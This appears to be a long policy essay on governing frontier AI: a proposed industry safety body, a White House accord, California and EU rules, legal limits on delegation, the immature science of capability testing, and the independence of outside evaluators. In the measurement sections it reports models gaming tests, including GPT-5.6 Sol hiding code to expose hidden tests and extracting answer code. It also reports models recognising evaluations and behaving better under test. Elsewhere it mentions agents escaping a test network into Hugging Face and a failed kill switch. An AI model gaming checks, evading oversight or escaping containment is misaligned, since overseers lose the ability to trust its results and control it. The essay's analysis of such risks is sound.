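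SAFA would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and qualifying outside auditors. It would also turn the laboratories' existing promises into specific practices. For example, several developers have promised to test for dangerous capabilities, and a SAFA standard could specify which tests to run and who should check the results. The three companies and Microsoft already have a joint organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, which identifies best practices, supports research and helps members share information. SAFA is meant to go further by producing rules that an auditor can check.

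As of September, the working group had not decided whether SAFA would test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, already does some testing, but some members doubted that it had enough resources to test increasingly complex models.

The companies had reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI, about becoming chief executive. Others under discussion for senior posts included Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. The group was considering Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI, for scientific adviser. It had reportedly not yet contacted everyone on the list. These candidates would bring political weight and technical skill, but Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI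 Foundation and would be advising on standards for OpenAI.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. It has four layers of control within each company: technical and organisational controls on the models, an internal team that monitors them, an external auditor and an independent committee of the board.

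If an agent under test tried to enter a government website, the controls should block it and the internal team should notice the attempt. The auditor would check whether both had happened, and the directors could demand an explanation if they had not. Large companies manage their accounts in much the same way, and the arrangement needs no new institution.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports the timetable that the White House and the companies agreed to on 3 December. By the end of that month, the companies should form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce a process for introducing controls. They committed to having minimum standards for the controls by 31 January 2027 and "will aim to" have a board committee meet by then.

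The main weakness is that each layer is either part of the company or paid by it, and the company sets the standards for its own controls. An auditor could truthfully report that a developer had followed its own rules, however lax they were. SAFA could supply the common standard that the accord lacks. But Zuckerberg, whose company signed the accord, rejects industry-wide coordination. He thinks each company should be responsible for its own products, and the accord commits its signatories to little more than that.

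### Rivals, antitrust and penalties

SAFA would decide which models count as frontier and therefore need evaluation. Meta and many developers that publish their models' weights would probably be outside the first round, but SAFA's standards could apply to them later. Some people in the industry worry that this would create a barrier to entry, particularly for developers of open models, who might have little say in the rules.

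Suppose SAFA required every developer to be able to shut down a model within an hour. A company that ran the model in its own data centres could comply, but one that had published the weights could not. The rule might be a sensible precaution, but it would also get rid of some of the founders' cheapest competitors. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether safety or reducing competition had been the stronger reason for the rule.

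American antitrust law is another obstacle. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit learned that the National Fire Protection Association might approve plastic conduit. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the steel companies' campaign inside a private standards body was not immune from antitrust law.

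FINRA has much better protection from antitrust suits, largely because the SEC supervises it. In 2015, the Supreme Court refused antitrust immunity to a North Carolina dental board that the state had authorised but did not actively supervise. The board, run mostly by practising dentists, had tried to stop cheaper competitors from whitening teeth. SAFA's founders also gave up the best legal protection available when they went ahead without government oversight. They could probably publish a test method safely, but an agreement among three rivals to delay their next models would be much riskier. SAFA might therefore avoid the strictest standards even if its members wanted them.

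It is also unclear what SAFA could do to a developer that broke its rules because, as Stan notes, nobody has yet set out its enforcement powers. A broker that FINRA expels loses its business, but a developer that left SAFA could keep selling its models. The chemical industry's experience with self-regulation is discouraging. American chemical companies started a safety programme called Responsible Care after the 1984 Bhopal disaster. Andrew King and Michael Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) found that participating companies improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-participants.

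SAFA's standards could have some legal force even without government oversight, though only against developers that claimed to follow them. A company that publicly claims to meet a standard, and does not, may be deceiving its customers, and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can take action against deceptive claims. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, has called on the US government to establish formal safety standards and a regulator, so at least one of SAFA's founders apparently does not regard self-regulation as enough.

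### The democratic objection

The other position rests on the difference between estimating a risk and deciding whether to accept it. A model might speed up medical research enough to save 1,000 lives a year, but also have a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of enabling an attack that kills 100,000 people. The expected loss from an attack is ten lives a year, so someone who counted only expected deaths would release the model.

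Many citizens would still object. They might think one enormous disaster is worse than the same number of deaths spread over centuries, or that it is unfair to endanger people who will get none of the benefits. A more accurate estimate than 1 in 10,000 would not resolve these objections.

Consent is also a problem. Patients can refuse an X-ray, and hospital radiologists choose their work, but nobody can opt out of the risk from a dangerous model. The people exposed can at least vote out a government that accepts too much risk, but not the directors of OpenAI or the members of a commission that elects its own successors. The objection is more serious for SAFA than for a scientific commission, because developers profit from accepting the risk.

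The usual reply is Majone's argument about credible commitment, which uses independent central banks as its example. Few people consider those banks undemocratic, but elected politicians often choose the banks' goals. In Britain, the government sets a target of 2% inflation and the Bank of England decides how to reach it. No legislature has given AI experts an equivalent target. California's law defines a catastrophe as a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. This definition sets a threshold for severity but no limit on the probability of catastrophe that a developer may accept.

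Elected governments answer only to their own voters. A model developed in San Francisco could harm people in Nairobi, who have no vote in California. An international commission could consider their interests, but they could not remove its members either. This weakens the democratic case for leaving everything to the governments that host developers, but it is a weak argument for leaving the decision to scientists.

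### California's plan

California, where several of the largest developers are based, has come closest in the United States to putting into practice the view that elected governments should set safety standards. On 18 November 2026 the state published recommendations prepared with four outside experts, including the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the main proposal, which is that the state, rather than the companies, should set baseline standards for every developer to follow. Governor Gavin Newsom accused President Trump of allowing "the fox to guard the henhouse".

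Private experts would still do much of the technical work. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* explains that licensed verification organisations would turn the state's standards into tests, assess models continually and send regulators their unredacted findings. For example, the state could decide that no model may give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, and a verification organisation would work out how to measure such help.

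These organisations might be reluctant to upset the companies that hire them. A METR staff member told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The report therefore suggests that state officials might assign evaluations to auditors, and says the state should be able to revoke their licences. It would also cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours.

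The most contentious recommendation would let officials order an immediate shutdown when there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of a model. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that would work and lift the order once the danger had passed. The developer could challenge the order in court after it took effect.

Anthropic has drafted a federal bill with the opposite sequence. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that only the Department of Commerce could seek to stop a model, and it would first have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. The bill would also override some state laws on outside evaluation and incident reporting. Judicial approval protects hospitals and other users from a mistaken shutdown, but it takes time. In the September incident, a model ran for more than two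 hours after an automatic kill switch failed, and a judge might need longer than that to read the application. The California sequence looks better for a model that is spreading, while Anthropic's is easier to defend for a planned release that can wait a week.

None of California's recommendations is binding yet, but CIO Dive reports that Newsom has signed two related bills. Senate Bill 813, which passed the Assembly 67 to 6 according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*, sets up the framework for verification organisations. A version of the bill that predates enactment gave the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to act on selecting and regulating them. Assembly Bill 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence. The two laws cover who may check a model, but the baseline standards still need new legislation.

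CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) reports that Newsom wanted state agencies to start preparing for such laws before legislators passed them. His elected successor, Xavier Becerra, calls the recommendations "a starting point that I will build on". If Becerra dropped the shutdown power, the four experts could not stop him. Supporters of public authority would consider that a strength. Critics worried about commitment would point out that a safety rule could disappear in the same way whenever an election favored the industry.

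### The European Union's route

In the EU, elected legislators have written the main duties into law. Under the AI Act, developers of models with "systemic risk" must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes such risk above a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can change this threshold, but the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, can veto the change within three months. This process is faster than passing a new law and still leaves the final decision to elected politicians.

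The detailed guidance on complying with the EU's AI Act is in a voluntary Code of Practice. Thirteen independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting and took comments from about a thousand participants. They published the final text in July 2025, after roughly ten months. The Commission and the member states then judged it adequate. Developers that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while others must show it another way. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed, but Meta refused.

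The experts therefore wrote much of the practical standard, and public authorities decided whether to accept it. But the Code does not settle the most political question, which is how much systemic risk is acceptable. Each developer is expected to define its own criteria, explain them and apply them before release, and the Commission's AI Office can challenge the result.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model, restrict or recall it, and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The AI Act also provides for a scientific panel of up to 60 experts, independent of developers, who help develop evaluation methods. If they believe a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, they can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", and the Commission can then investigate.

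The panel would be well suited to writing parts of a frontier standard, such as how to test for skill in cyberattack. Under the Act's formal process, however, the Commission asks the European standards organisations to write "harmonised standards", and a developer that follows one is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. Company employees do much of the drafting in those organisations. Giving the scientific panel a larger role would reduce the industry's influence and still leave the final decision with public officials, who answer to voters indirectly because the European Parliament can dismiss the Commission as a whole.

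### What the law allows governments to hand over

American courts have long objected to private bodies that make binding law. In 1935 Congress let the largest coal producers, with the agreement of miners' representatives, set wages and hours for the whole industry. The Supreme Court struck this down in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), largely because it gave some companies power over their competitors. Congress then let boards of producers propose minimum coal prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or change. The Court upheld that arrangement in 1940.

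A dispute about horse racing shows how much it matters whether a government agency can change a private body's rules. In 2020 Congress authorised a private authority to write national safety rules for the sport. The FTC had to approve any rule that was consistent with the statute, even if it thought the rule unwise. A federal appeals court found this unconstitutional in 2022. Within weeks, Congress gave the FTC the power to change the rules, and appeals courts have since accepted that part of the scheme.

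The Supreme Court returned to the subject in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telecommunications companies pay into a fund that subsidises phone and internet services for rural areas, schools and poor households. A private non-profit company estimates every quarter how much the fund will need, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses the estimate to calculate what each company owes. If the FCC does nothing for 14 days, the figures take effect. The Court upheld the system by six votes to three, because the private company only advises and the FCC can overrule it.

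For frontier AI, this means Congress could ask a scientific body, or even SAFA, to draft standards, provided a federal agency had the final say and Congress gave that agency some guidance about the purpose and limits of its power. Enforcement needs similar supervision. A federal appeals court held in 2024 that FINRA probably cannot expel a firm until the SEC has a chance to review the decision.

An international body would face the further difficulty that its updates to an AI standard would probably have no legal effect in the United States until an American authority adopted them. Countries that belong to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on the ozone layer, meet regularly to decide how much of certain chemicals each may still use. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), environmentalists asked an American court to enforce one of these decisions. The court refused and treated the decision as a political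 commitment, partly because letting an international body change American law would raise serious constitutional questions.

EU law starts from a similar principle. In *Meroni* (1958), the European Court of Justice held that public authorities may give outside bodies clearly defined executive tasks but not broad discretion over policy. *James Elliott Construction* (2016) concerned a harmonised standard for stone used in construction. A private organisation had written the standard, but at the Commission's request, and the Commission had published a reference to it. The court therefore held that the standard was part of EU law and that the court could interpret it.

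The complaint in a 2022 case about cigarettes shows that whoever designs a test can loosen a limit without changing the number. EU legislators had set limits on tar and nicotine, but the law relied on measurement methods from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a private body. A Dutch anti-smoking group complained that the testing machines left open tiny filter holes that smokers cover with their fingers and lips, so the machines recorded much less tar than people inhaled. The court allowed legislators to refer to ISO methods, but held that these could not bind the general public unless the EU had officially published them. Similarly, an AI standard that allowed "no substantial help" with a cyberattack would be weak if the developers' own test seldom detected such help.

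| Arrangement | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists advise and a public body decides | Lawful | Lawful |
| A private body drafts the rules and a public body approves them | Lawful if the public body has the final say | Lawful, and courts can interpret the text |
| A regulation adopts whatever the private body publishes next | Federal agencies must name a particular edition | A new harmonised standard has legal effect only after the Commission publishes its reference |
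| A private body makes binding policy on its own | Unlawful | Unlawful |

So neither legal system prevents scientists from writing standards for frontier AI, but both make it difficult for governments to use a fully dynamic reference, which would adopt every future revision of a standard automatically. A country could still update its rules quickly if an agency could approve a revision in two or three weeks.

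### National institutes as a source of expertise

An agency's right to overrule outside experts means little if nobody on its staff understands their draft. If SAFA sent the Department of Commerce a 300-page testing standard and the department had only three qualified reviewers, it would probably approve whatever it received. National AI safety institutes, such as CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, are one way to avoid this.

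In *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards for Frontier AI Safety* (2024), Kristina Fort argued that AI safety institutes are well placed to help set standards because they combine technical staff with the status of a government body. Intelligence agencies can also tell the institutes about threats they would not describe to an independent commission. An institute could write a test for cyberattack skills, try it on several companies' models, and ask its counterparts in Japan or Canada to replicate the results. Ministers would then decide what score was unacceptable.

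The institutes are not yet strong enough for this role. They mostly depend on developers' cooperation, and Anthropic was free to withhold a new model from the British institute in September. US limits on access are also a problem for Britain. CAISI reportedly lacks resources, which is easier to fix because Congress could give it more money, although it would still have to compete for staff with the companies whose models it tests. A legal right to examine models before release would probably help more, because an institute could then check a developer's safety claims itself, whether SAFA, a scientific commission or the government's own staff set the standard.

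## Is there enough science to write a frontier AI standard?

A government institute with plenty of staff and a legal right to examine models would still need something reliable to measure. Some sceptics think AI testing is so immature that any numerical limit would be arbitrary. Supporters of early standards reply that radiologists adopted safety rules decades before anyone knew how much cancer a given dose of radiation caused. The answer depends largely on the type of rule.

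A numerical limit requires a way for inspectors to measure exposure to the hazard, a rough scientific estimate of how harm grows with exposure, and a decision about how much harm is acceptable. For radiation protection, these are dosemeters, the ICRP's estimates of risk per sievert, and its dose limits. Frontier AI has unreliable measurements, very little evidence linking them to harm, and no agreed level of acceptable risk.

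### One model, several measurements

The nearest equivalent to a radiation dose is a model's capability in a dangerous field. Training compute is easier to measure, but *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls it a very imperfect proxy for risk. Capability tests should be a better proxy if two competent laboratories testing the same model get about the same result.

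In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic software. On one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests its work had to pass. On another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

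METR normally counts such attempts as failures because the model did not solve the task. But finding the hidden tests also takes skill, so the attempts could arguably be counted as successes or left out. The choice greatly changed the result.

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
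| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Suppose a standard required stricter containment for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would fall below that limit if cheating counted as failure, and above it otherwise. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It relied on other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI and the general trend in AI progress, to conclude that the model was not significantly ahead of the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research. That conclusion may well be right, but it is an expert opinion, which an inspector could not use to enforce a limit.

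A score can also depend on the software around the model. ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation, publishes puzzle games whose rules a model has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results, published in September 2026, for one model under two set-ups. In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it writes, and Astra's best score was 62.7%. The other set-up uses OpenAI-designed features that preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories. With these features, Astra scored up to 99.9%, and 96.7% with its reasoning setting at "none".

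OpenAI reported a similar effect with its previous model in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Such differences are easy to overlook. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the figures came from different set-ups. TNW, a technology site, acknowledges in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had made the same comparison.

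Both of Astra's scores are valid. The standard set-up allows companies' models to be compared on equal terms, while the other shows what a model can do with its developer's own tools. A regulator could make results comparable by fixing the set-up, but a criminal would not keep to it. A test for dangerous skills should therefore use the strongest set-up available, though stronger ones may appear after the test. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, warn that testers may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than its later users will have.

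Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test, as the UN Panel's members have warned. In September 2025 Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported that the share of cases in which a model showed signs of recognising a test rose from 2% to 20.6% during a training run. A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, a problem that does not arise when measuring radiation.

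This makes even good results hard to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, which METR found somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might become more concerned, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. A regulator who saw the rate of cheating fall from one model to the next could not assume that the models had become safer.

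### From a test score to harm

Even a perfect measure of a model's capability would not be enough to estimate how many people it is likely to hurt. One way to get closer is to give some people access to AI, withhold it from others, and compare what they can do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a working laboratory.

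The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. The participants attempted five tasks that together resembled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They gave 77 of the participants, chosen at random, access to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual filters on dangerous requests. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. Nobody taught either group the techniques, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

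The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

Other results were more favourable to AI. About 69% of the participants who had AI succeeded in growing human cells, compared with 55% of those without it, and the group with AI generally got further through each procedure. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

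Too few participants finished the core tasks for the trial to show clearly whether AI helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. They would have needed roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as they had, to detect a doubling from the actual rate of 6.6% by the usual statistical conventions.

They also looked for something like a dose-response curve. Among the participants with AI, heavier users were not significantly more likely to succeed in growing cells. This is weak evidence, because people chose how much to use the models, and those who were struggling may have asked more questions. The result still does not support a simple rule that doubling AI help doubles the danger.

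The results appeared in February 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published that July, treats all three models in that newer family as "High" capability in biological and chemical risk. The trial's upper estimate of about 2.6 may not hold for them. A larger trial would give a more precise estimate, but developers would probably have replaced the tested models by the time the results appeared.

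Industries with very rare disasters have another way to estimate harm. According to Koessler and colleagues, American aviation guidance says that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur at most once in a billion flight-hours. Engineers check this by studying how often individual parts fail and calculating how those failures could combine, since one aircraft would need about 114,000 years to fly a billion hours.

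Ziosi and colleagues describe attempts to do something similar for AI. An analyst might divide a ransomware attack into steps, estimate how often criminals complete each one unaided, and use test scores to estimate how much a model would help. Suppose an attack has four steps and criminals complete each one half the time, so about 6% of attacks succeed. If a model raised the success rate on two of the steps to 80%, 16% of attacks would succeed. But if the analyst could only narrow the new rate to between 60% and 90% from the test scores, the estimate would range from 9% to 20%.

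The method is useful because other experts can see and challenge each guess. However, the final figure is only as accurate as the guesses, and for some dangers, such as losing control of a model, analysts have almost no past cases to base them on.

### No agreed level of acceptable risk

Regulators in other industries often publish the level of risk they will tolerate. In the British nuclear industry, the risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. No government appears to have set a comparable figure for frontier AI.

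Developers mostly use capability thresholds, such as OpenAI's "High", to decide when to add safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues point out that these thresholds describe what a model can do and often omit other things that determine the risk. A model that gives expert advice on viruses might be acceptable if only fifty vetted biologists can use it, but unacceptable if anyone can download it.

Many developers also judge a new model by how much risk it adds to a baseline, such as a rival's model or their own previous one. This is reasonable for a single decision, since withholding a model does little good if people can easily get an equally dangerous one elsewhere. But each release can raise the baseline for the next. If each release made a catastrophe 10% more likely than the last, ten releases would multiply the risk by about 2.6, even though no single developer would have made a large change.

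Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate bodies to decide how much risk is too much. Regulators would have to weigh harms against benefits, consider the cost of precautions, and decide how cautious to be when the estimates are poor.

### Radiation rules before the dose-response curve

The ICRP also started without most of the science. Its first recommendations, in 1928, contained no dose limit. It recommended that X-ray and radium staff work no more than seven hours a day and five days a week, and take at least a month's holiday a year. It also specified how much lead should shield them from the X-ray tube. An inspector could check these rules with a calendar, a clock and a ruler. Doctors knew that radiation burned skin and damaged blood, but could not calculate how many cancers a small dose would cause.

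A numerical limit followed in 1934, after physicists had agreed on a unit of exposure, the roentgen. National Academies Press' *History of Radiation Regulation in Medicine* gives the limit as 0.2 roentgen a day. The limit was based on a proposal the physicist Arthur Mutscheller made in the 1920s, that a hundredth of the dose that reddens skin was safe over a month, partly because staff in well-run X-ray departments seemed healthy. Reddening took about 600 roentgens, so a hundredth was 6 roentgens a month, or 0.2 a day.

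So the ICRP could measure radiation and knew of one visible kind of harm, but it had no curve relating dose to cancer, and it set the limit far too high by today's standards. In modern units 0.2 roentgen is about 2 mSv, so a worker could have received the present yearly limit in about ten days. The American advisory body halved the figure in 1936. According to *History of the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP)*, the commission cut its own limit by about half in 1950 and later by a further two-thirds. It adopted its present limits in 1990.

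This history supports setting standards early, but mostly standards about conduct. The rules on lead shielding and working hours reduced people's doses, whatever the true relationship between dose and harm. The first numerical limit probably also helped, since some workers would otherwise have received more, but it gave false reassurance to anyone who thought that 0.2 roentgen a day was harmless.

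The comparison with AI has an important weakness. Radiologists could learn from burns, which appeared within weeks and usually injured one person at a time. The worst accident with an AI model might come without such a warning. That is a reason to write rules earlier, but it also means that the people who wrote a bad rule might not discover their mistake until it was too late.

### A capability limit and a containment rule

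A standard might bar developers from releasing any model that more than doubles a novice's chance of completing the core tasks in the biology trial. Hong and colleagues' result would not show whether the models of mid-2025 complied, because the confidence interval includes ratios above and below two.

Even with an exact measurement, someone would have to justify the word "doubles". Suppose 1,000 people a year attempted such work intending to hurt others. A doubling from 6.6% would add 66 successes a year. If one success in a million led to an attack, that would mean one extra attack about every 15,000 years, and the rule might be needlessly strict. If one in a thousand did, it would mean one extra attack about every 15 years, and the rule would be far too lenient. Regulators could not choose a sensible limit without some idea of which figure was closer to the truth.

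A containment rule avoids most of this difficulty because it doesn't depend on a precise estimate of harm. It might require developers to test agents with hacking skills only on machines that have no route to the internet, and to be able to stop every agent within ten minutes. An inspector could try to reach an outside address from the test network, then order a shutdown without warning and time it. Such a drill might have revealed that the kill switch in the September incident was faulty.

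Reporting rules are similar. If a developer has 48 hours to report an agent's escape, an inspector needs to know when staff discovered the escape and when they sent the report. The regulator can require the report without first estimating how dangerous the escape was.

Conduct rules still involve some judgment about risk. Someone has to choose which models they cover, and choosing ten minutes takes as much judgment as choosing 20 mSv. But mistakes in conduct rules do less harm than mistakes in capability limits. If a crude compute threshold wrongly covers a harmless model, its developer has to test it under inconvenient conditions for a few weeks, whereas the public may lose the model altogether if a capability limit wrongly covers it.

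The main limitation of containment is that it ends when the developer releases the model. Before release, someone has to decide whether the model is safe enough for the public to use. Some researchers want developers to justify that decision with a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Several hazardous industries already use safety cases, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have begun to use them for some risks.

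Without knowing the harm curve, a regulator can require a safety case but will find it harder to decide whether to accept it. Suppose a developer argues that its agents cannot escape from a test network, and shows that hired hackers failed in all 300 attempts. By a common statistical rule of thumb, this supports 95% confidence that the chance of success is below 1% per attempt. But about 1,200 agents took part in the test that led to the Hugging Face breach. If each had tried once, a 1% success rate would mean about 12 escapes. The 1% limit also applies to the agents only if they are no better at escaping than the hackers were.

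Ziosi and colleagues question whether safety cases suit frontier AI. Engineers developed them for mature systems with well-understood hazards, and an argument about known dangers cannot rule out one that nobody has thought of. A long, persuasive safety case could therefore falsely reassure regulators. This is a good reason to begin with narrow claims that outsiders can try to disprove directly, such as that a test network is secure. A claim that a model will not contribute to any catastrophe is much harder to check.

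### What would settle the dispute

The measurement problem is probably the easiest to reduce. Five laboratories could test the same model by the same written procedure, without seeing one another's results, and publish how much their scores differed. Chemists routinely do this before they adopt a new analytical method. The procedure would have to specify how to score cheating and what tools and memory the model may use, since those choices changed METR's and ARC Prize's results so much. If one laboratory still got 11 hours and another got 71, the test would not be ready for a standard.

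Finding out whether scores predict harm would take longer. Evaluators would have to publish their results before release, and developers would have to report incidents afterwards. Researchers could then check whether models that often broke out of simulated networks also caused more real breaches. Existing incident databases rely heavily on voluntary reports and tend to include whatever attracted publicity, so the mandatory registry some scientists want would be a considerable improvement. Near misses would be especially useful to record because they are more common than disasters.

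Even with good reporting, the evidence might stay ambiguous for years. There are few frontier models, and a developer that saw an alarming score would presumably add safeguards. The model might then cause no incidents, which would make an accurate test look wrong.

Legislators can set the acceptable level of risk before any of this research is done. California, for example, could cap the yearly probability of the catastrophes its law already defines at 1 in 100,000 for each developer. Nobody could yet measure compliance reliably, and a strict numerical test would give developers a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using such figures mainly to help choose capability thresholds, not to decide anything on their own. If the best analysis put the risk at a proposed threshold anywhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 million, part of that range would exceed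 the cap, and officials could set a lower threshold until better evidence justified raising it.

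## Could the body stay independent of AI developers?

Officials who set such a threshold would rely on estimates that come largely from the companies it restricts. Even without bribery, a rule-making body can end up serving the interests of those it should constrain, which political scientists call capture. Developers could influence a scientific body through the information they give it, its funding, its staff and the drafts it starts from.

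### What outsiders can see

In 2021 Facebook admitted that data it had given to academics studying misinformation left out about half of its American users. It blamed a technical error. Some researchers had already spent months on the data. An Italian academic discovered the omission by comparing the data with a report Facebook had published separately. Without that report, the researchers would probably have gone on publishing wrong results in good faith.

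AI evaluators have usually been able to get access to a model only from its developer. METR, then called ARC Evals, tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in 2023, but the 2024 blog post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* found little sign that METR had been given special access since. According to a statement reproduced in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR had no formal agreements with developers at that stage, though they had given it some non-public access and free computing credits. Access improved in spring 2026, when four laboratories let METR study their unreleased models. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR thanked the companies for more direct access and more editorial independence than earlier evaluators had received.

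Outside evaluators had mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Then OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, in an incident that arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught it, and that evaluators need to work inside the company with the same access as employees. In September Anthropic promised to admit such "embedded" evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same.

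Anthropic has so far done more to keep its promise. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and its practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can question these publicly. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish.

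OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November with the AI research groups METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on their task, the groups may see material including unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. The conditions vary considerably.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
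|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic (six people) | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed | Covers a single training run |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI (six people, four months) | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control | OpenAI can withhold information and selects the staff Apollo may interview |
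| Transluce at OpenAI (six weeks) | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that none of the four could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees at all. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to meet other staff. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) carries both views. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the evaluator's team. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

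The rules on publication are better than these complaints suggest. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that someone had switched off a monitoring system for a weekend, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or the logs to publish this. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain the limits of its work as essential.

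Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, welcomed the programme but thought it fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. That seems fair. Both companies also chose their evaluators, and Reuters reported that both at first sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish. The companies could change the terms again after an embarrassing report.

A legal right of access would prevent that. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an Illinois law that, from January 2028, will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to have independent audits with published summaries. The EU's Code of Practice already commits its signatories to give qualified evaluators adequate access, information and time. But under the Illinois law the developer commissions the audit, so it still chooses the auditor. A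 scientific body would be safer if it could pick the evaluator and the developer had to admit them.

The law should also let evaluators choose which records to examine. Suppose 1% of the messages that agents exchanged during a test showed them planning to escape. An evaluator who read 500 messages at random would have a better than 99% chance of seeing at least one. If the developer chose the 500, the evaluator might see none, even if the developer honestly picked the messages it thought most relevant.

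### Who pays

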